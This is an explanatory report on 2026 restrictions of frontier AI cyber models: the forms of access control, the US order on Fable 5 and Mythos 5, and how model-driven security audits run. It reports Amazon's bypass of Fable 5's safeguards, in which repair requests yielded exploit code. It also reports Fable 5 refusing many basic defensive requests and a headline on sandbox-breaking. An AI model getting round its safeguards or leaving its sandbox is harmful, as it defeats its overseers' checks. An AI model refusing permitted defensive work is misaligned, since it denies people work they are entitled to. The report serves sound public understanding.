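# Restricting the most capable AI models from cyber defenders

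## What does it mean to restrict an AI model from defenders?

Restricting an AI model from cyber defenders means withholding some or all of its security skills from people who would use them to protect software and networks. This became a practical question in 2026. By then OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built models that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, often without human help. Those skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, so the two companies, and for some weeks the US government, limited who could use frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) and for what.

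In this report, a defender is anyone who finds, fixes or guards against weaknesses in software or networks with the owner's permission or for the public's benefit. This includes a bank's security staff, the outside firm the bank pays to try to break in, a student who reports a bug in a browser, and a volunteer who maintains a free software library. When a company restricts a model, these defenders lose different things depending on the work they do.

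### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. For example, a program might display photographs from image files that each contain a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length in bytes. The program reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption, reads the number, and copies that many bytes into the reserved space. The programmer forgot to check that the number is 64 or less, and that missing check is a vulnerability. If someone opens a file whose number is 500, the program writes 436 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever the computer had stored there.

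One way to find such a flaw is to read the code and check whether anything limits each number that comes from outside the program. Another is to feed the program millions of damaged files and wait for a crash. A security audit is a systematic search of a whole codebase or system for flaws, so that its owner can fix them.

A suspicious line may be harmless, because an earlier part of the program may already reject long captions. So the finder makes a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Here, that is an image with the number 500 and a caption of 500 letter A's. If the viewer crashes, the flaw is confirmed. Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have good reason to want such proof. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg of the widely used download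 tool curl, who was spending hours a day on a flood of security reports, many of them really good.

A crash is a nuisance, but an intruder usually wants control. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to cause an effect, and for this effect the 436 surplus bytes can't all be A's. They have to overwrite the piece of memory that determines which instruction the processor runs next, and point it at instructions of the attacker's choosing. Modern systems have protections against exactly this, so a serious exploit often strings several vulnerabilities together. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whom Willison also quoted, said that Claude Mythos Preview could combine three, four or sometimes five. (That model, from April 2026, was the first of the tier that Anthropic calls Mythos-class.)

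The repair is one line that rejects any file giving a caption length above 64. The old proof of concept now fails, but a file that gives the length as −1 may still get through. If the program stores the length in a form that allows negative values, −1 passes the check because it is below 64, and the copying routine may then treat it as an enormous positive number. Someone has to attack the repaired program to discover that the repair has failed.

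Real flaws can be about this small. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Willison traced the fix in OpenBSD's public code to one added condition, which skips network data whose starting number is too low. The surrounding lines date from the 1990s and early 2000s. Anthropic also reported a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

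Companies also hire red teams to find out what an intruder could do with a flaw in their systems. Red-teaming means imitating an attacker, with authorisation, to test defences. The team emails the doctored photograph to an employee, takes over the machine if it can, and sees how close it gets to the payroll before anyone notices. Penetration testing is a narrower, authorised attempt to break into a particular system. Both often require a working exploit, not just a way to crash the program.

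Attackers and defenders do mostly the same work. Both read the code, both build the file that crashes the viewer, and both may go on to write the exploit. They differ in whether the owner has authorised the work and in whether the result goes to the maintainer for repair or is used in a break-in. Neither difference is visible in the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing either a patch or an attack. OpenAI conceded there that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions had caused friction for good-faith work. A skill that serves both attack and defence is usually called dual use.

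A company that runs such a model can see the request and the code, but not the owner's permission, which is in a contract or an email. The company must therefore guess from the text whether the user has permission, check who the user is, or withhold the capability from everyone. Companies now restrict models in all three ways.

### Five forms of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to withhold a model from everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains "critical", a level in the company's own rules, as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected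 systems without a person guiding each step. When a developer decides to withhold a model, every defender outside the company loses all of the model's skills. The loss is hard to estimate because it consists of flaws that nobody has used the model to look for.

Under vetted access, the developer releases a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for Mythos Preview, began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying for a place.

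Restricting a model shuts out defenders who can't meet the developer's access requirements, which can include credentials as well as good intentions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the company's current rules. Independent researchers may apply for the lowest tier, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real. Exploit development and authorised penetration testing fall under a higher tier, which is open only to organisations. A small testing firm without the standard industry accreditations must, among other things, have been in business for a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the top tier, which covers attacks on critical infrastructure with the owner's consent.

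A third approach is to release the model to the public but block dangerous uses. A safety classifier, a separate AI system, checks both requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The developer decides in advance what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a clear example. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is available on application. When Fable blocks a request for an exploit or a penetration test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

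So if a Fable user with the photo viewer asked for a code review, the model would probably point out the missing check and repair it. A request to turn the crash into a working exploit would go to the older model. An ordinary programmer loses little from this, but an unvetted penetration tester loses a good deal, and some of that loss is deliberate. When Anthropic launched the first public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being conservative and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model. The boundary also changes between versions. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's own count of about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

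A government can also order a restriction, whatever the developer thinks of its customers. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including vetted defenders, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A milder form is a government request that the company accepts. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

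Finally, a developer can withdraw access it has already granted. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it may temporarily revoke access to its cyber models when suspicious traffic exceeds set thresholds, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Users also report losing access by mistake. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported having approved access for more than a month, losing it through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, and then failing the new identity check. Losing access in the middle of a job is a different problem from never having had it, because a tester who is cut off after finding the caption flaw but before testing the repair is left with a known flaw and a patch that may not work.

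### The main steps of 2026

All five forms of restriction appeared within the year, often in combination. Two of the entries below concern Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) described its two tiers. Blue gives access to a general model without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Red gives access to a specialised model for validating exploits and more advanced research. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) covered the Astra announcement, and *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) covered the newest of the specialised models.

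| Date (2026) | Step | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex | Security users who pass identity and trust checks get wider use of its cyber skills |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview goes to 11 partner organisations and over 40 others, and the public gets nothing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anyone may use it, with classifiers |
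| 12 to 30 June | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At first no customer has either model; on 26 June Mythos 5 returns for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien reported |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol | Only customers approved by the US administration |
| 10 August | OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue and Red | Vetted defenders, with more freedom in Red |
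| 1 September | OpenAI sets the terms for GPT-6 Astra's release | The strongest cyber functions go to a small group of testers, and a safeguarded version to the public |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program | Three tiers replace a single level of access |
| 5 November | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to Johnson |

### The dispute

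The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to work with a highly capable model before attackers have one. A vulnerability stays dangerous until the maintainer has written a fix and users have installed it, and a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities gives its user many ways to break in. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands. In an Anthropic test quoted by Willison, an independent software developer, it also wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". Both companies sell the models in question, and Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He had no access himself but still thought extra time for trusted teams was a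 reasonable trade-off. Newer support comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported the institute's finding that two OpenAI models had, on their own, compromised a hardened imitation of a company network in which the designers had not deliberately left a way through.

Critics reply that restrictions bind people who follow the rules, while attackers use other models. Their usual example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks against American frontier models one to two months older, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)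 reported that after the June order, security leaders including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed an open letter arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Some signatories have a commercial stake; Sophos, for example, sells security products. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The same complaint is made about the companies' own schemes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel outgunned even inside Daybreak Blue, because attackers run open-weight models with the guardrails removed. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some legitimate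 work by agencies and businesses trying to secure their own systems.

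## What happened when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. By Friday night, a US government order on foreign nationals had left nobody able to use either model. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Most of the public record of those three weeks comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials, or security professionals who wanted the models back.

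### Before the release

Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic was handling Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post story in which two anonymous White House officials said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. In their account, Anthropic sent the government a list of 111 organisations due to get early access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. When officials checked the additions, they found a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

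Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware (*SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*). The White House asked Anthropic to cut off the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. In 2024 it earned about $1.9 million and employed seven people there. The suspicion concerns its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. Officials then considered export controls but held off once the carrier had lost access, according to a press article on the website of the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat.

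Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post. His ownership matters because a story about earlier doubts makes Amazon's part in the shutdown, described below, look less decisive.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

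### Amazon's call and the Friday shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally raised the matter with senior officials. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

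Amazon had no obvious reason to hurt Anthropic. It is Anthropic's largest investor, with a cumulative stake of about $13 billion according to Tom's Hardware, and it offers Claude models to its cloud customers. It also may not have decided on its own to run the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

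Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday's events. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further explanation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and that the controls were a last resort.

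Both versions could be largely true. According to a copy of Politico's report, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Amodei told officials that the bypass was specific and less risky than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Someone who believed that would have seen little reason to pull a model on 90 minutes' notice. An official who had just heard from six companies might well have thought the same answer complacent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

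The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) described threats of criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. So the order covered a Canadian engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa, as well as a bank in Frankfurt.

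The restriction took effect immediately, and Anthropic blocked all users, saying it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show a user's citizenship.

The order did not restrict Anthropic's other models, so programmers who had been using Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model. The vetted Glasswing partners lost more, because the public models would not do all the work that Mythos 5 did.

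Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the restrictions. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied that rule to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

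The order also raised the question of whether anything had been exported. Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce could argue that access lets a foreign laboratory slowly take the technology through distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument strained, since export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued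 to have the order set aside.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Officials gave fuller reasons elsewhere, mostly anonymously.

The most direct argument was that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports this reasoning and adds that another security researcher had also claimed a jailbreak in the first days.

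The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The source did not say which group it was or how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company. The suspicion may stem from the SK Telecom affair. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly SK Telecom. If that was the only concern about Chinese access, the order added little protection, because Anthropic had already closed the suspected route.

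Distrust of Anthropic also played a part. The Post's sources said that officials had lost confidence in the company's management, first over the 50 extra organisations and then over Amazon's report. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the quarrel was connected to the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on frontier models may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

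Finally, an administration official explained to Axios why the order applied only to Anthropic. The official said Mythos had reached a new level of capability that no other model on the market had reached. Any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. This is the familiar argument for giving defenders a head start, with the government as the defender. It is also the reason that depends most on evidence, because it assumes that Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

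The government did not publish that evidence or the order itself, which became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

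CAISI has released no evaluation of the case. In early June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the tests behind the order, the factual basis for the military intelligence finding, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had measured them all against the same standard. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, is a fair list of what outsiders would need to judge the decision.

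### What Amazon found, and who has checked it

In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 repaired flawed code that it had refused to review for security problems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order, told Axios that proofs of concept like this one, which maintainers also use to check repairs, were what alarmed the White House.

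Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and it named three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from China. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration:

- from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models, so its presence on the list suggests an easy task.

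If the comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing on these tasks that a much weaker model didn't already offer. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which every model found, so it doesn't show whether the same approach could have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that Haiku and Kimi miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Stamos made a similar point to Axios, saying that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel (the core of a very widely used operating system) and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done so. Neither published a test of harder targets. Anthropic also didn't publish the code it used or say how many attempts each model needed, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

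One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Luta Security published her first post on the case, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on 15 June.

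She wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, the tests did not show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in real software. She argued that the model had fixed bugs, explained the fixes and written tests to confirm them, which is what defenders need from it. She also thought Anthropic could not remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

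Moussouris was not neutral. Anthropic picked her, she signed the open letter against the order, and her company works in the field that the order affected. But she had seen the document, and she published a description under her own name that Amazon or the government could have publicly corrected. Amazon stayed silent, and the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Her post supports Anthropic's description of what the researchers did, but it gives less support to the comparison between models because she reported no tests of her own.

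Her prediction about the repair was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company conceded that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The most favourable assessment of the safeguards is the hardest to weigh because it is public only through Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published its findings. Law firms and news outlets that repeated the phrase were relying on Anthropic's post. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led to the order. That is possible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

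### The open letter of 14 June

Two days after the order, a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" on freefable.org. They addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. AI Village, a community of security and AI researchers, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft the letter.

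- **Defenders depend on these models.** The signatories wrote that coders and security teams must have AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that they use frontier models every day in red-teaming and other defensive work. The order therefore took "the best models away from defenders".
- **Fable 5 was not exceptional.** Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, they wrote, but "not uniquely good", and AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year.
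- **Attackers could get the same help elsewhere.** According to the letter, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce what Amazon had found. The signatories also questioned whether the findings counted as offensive capability at all.
- **The safeguards were already strict.** They had been "a source of humor" among security workers on launch day, because Fable 5 turned down so many basic defensive requests.
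- **The order hurt American industry.** It created uncertainty in the market and put the country's lead in AI at risk, the signatories wrote, "without any real risk to justify it".

The signatories asked the government to lift the order and re-examine the analysis behind it. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that they also wanted a commitment to a new process for assessing AI risk. They did not object to all regulation. AI Village called for a more grounded and transparent process. Two days earlier, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

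Outsiders could most easily test the premise about Chinese and other rival models, since Kimi and GPT-5.5 were both available during the shutdown. That premise agrees with the results Anthropic later announced. The premise about dependence rests on the signatories' professional experience, which is some evidence, but they gave no measurements. The claim about markets and national leadership was a forecast made two days after the order. One part of the letter's case also weakens another, because whatever makes Fable 5 easier for attackers to replace also makes it easier for defenders to replace.

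The number of signatures grew quickly while Stamos kept the letter open. Defense One (2026) counted more than 30, Axios over 40 by Sunday evening, and Reuters more than 80. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than 100, and Axios reported nearly 150 by 16 June.

Other security companies besides Sophos had people among the signatories. Stamos was chief product officer at Corridor, a software security firm, and Chris Wysopal had co-founded Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. Employees of Nvidia and Google also signed, and Google belongs to Project Glasswing and offers Fable 5 on its cloud. These companies' interests differ, since one that sells code scanning might welcome limits on an AI model that does the same job. Academics from Johns Hopkins and other institutions signed too, as did the computer scientist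 Paul Vixie.

The letter's signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't seen it yet. Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, but most signatories relied on press coverage, Anthropic's statement and their own use of the models. The nearly 150 signatures are good evidence that experienced defenders thought the order was harmful, but they add little to what Moussouris reported about Amazon's findings.

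### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex named the partners, which Semafor put at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

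So for the next few days the government decided which defenders had the model. An American utility on the list could use Mythos 5, but a Glasswing partner in an allied country still could not. The letter did not mention Fable 5. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June, it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of American and foreign partners.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Some web pages give an earlier date. For example, corsummit (2026) says Fable 5 returned on 18 June with nationality checks. That date is wrong, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable 5 in force. Anthropic's own account of the return doesn't mention nationality checks.

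Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. "Approve" was an odd word to use because four weeks earlier the President had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models.

### What Anthropic promised

In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

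Anthropic described its side in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Before broadly releasing any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen government partners early access to test the model and its safeguards, with its engineers on hand. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will tell the government quickly and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It promised dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued work the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

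Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four proposed measures is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do. Amazon's finding would score low on this measure if Anthropic's comparison is sound. On 12 June the government and the company had no agreed scale, and they were arguing over whether calling a jailbreak "narrow" was a valid reason for less concern or an excuse.

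The exact terms of the agreement remain private. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also doesn't protect the customers who lost access to the models in June. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

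## How much do security audits depend on the strongest models?

During the June shutdown, defenders lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but could still use Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models. The two lost models are much better than the remaining models at some stages of a security audit and barely better at others.

### How a model-driven audit runs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the procedure Anthropic's security researchers use. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, then start Anthropic's coding tool with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. Engineers call the tools, prompts and checks around a model a harness.

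The model first rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely the file is to contain an interesting flaw. In the photo viewer with the missing caption check, a file of menu colours would score 1 and the file that reads captions would score 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest scores, so that they don't all report the same flaw.

The model reads the code in a file and looks for a possible flaw, for example that nothing limits the length of a caption. It tests this by making an image that should trigger the flaw and opening it in the program, and adds debugging code if the result is unclear. For memory errors like this one, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer reports an error as soon as the program accesses memory it shouldn't. The tool works equally well whichever model proposed the flaw, so a weak model's wrong guesses waste computing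 time but can be discarded before they reach a maintainer. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect logic flaws, such as a website showing one customer another customer's invoices, so ruling out false reports of these takes more judgement.

Another copy of the model then checks whether the flaw in each surviving report is real and interesting, which filters out bugs that would affect one user in a million. It also proposes a severity rating. People do most of the remaining work. A contractor reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again, someone checks that a fix doesn't already exist, and the maintainer receives a report, writes a patch and releases it.

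Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a similar pipeline. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), early trials in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code raised too many false alarms to use at scale. Mozilla credits the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that build and run a test for each suspected flaw. Once the pipeline exists, swapping in a new model is trivial, and Mozilla found that each upgrade made the pipeline better at finding flaws, producing proofs of concept and explaining what had gone wrong.

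Some of those proofs of concept are elaborate. One Firefox test had to imitate a malicious DNS server. Another, for a 15-year-old flaw, needed unusual conditions to occur together in distant parts of the browser. A stronger model helps most with this kind of work, where it has to keep track of many facts about the code and then build an input that proves the flaw is real. It helps less with choosing targets, because a cheap model can read every file. A stronger model can also draft a patch, but Mozilla's engineers still had to give every bug individual attention.

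### What the strongest models have found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview. Most partners had found hundreds each. Anthropic withheld the details to protect users who didn't yet have patches, and it didn't say who had rated the severity, so outsiders can't check the total. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with a false-alarm rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than human testers'.

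Mozilla's count is better evidence because Mozilla had to fix what the model found. Mozilla attributes 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview and rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla assigns a "high" rating based on the type of crash and generally doesn't build exploits, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone.

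Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times the number of flaws Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison overstates the difference between the models, because some of the increase must come from Mozilla's pipeline. After Anthropic's first batch of reports in February, Mozilla built its own harness and ran it on many machines at once. It first ran the harness with Opus 4.6, which found plenty of unknown flaws. Mozilla hasn't published a figure that separates the pipeline's effect from the model's.

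The famous old flaws, such as one in OpenBSD, show what a strong model can notice. Computers exchanging data report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each acknowledged stretch but not the start, which was normally harmless. But the numbers marking positions in the data wrap around, like a car's mileage counter, and OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If an attacker sent a start value about two billion positions away, the subtraction overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the stretch as beginning both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

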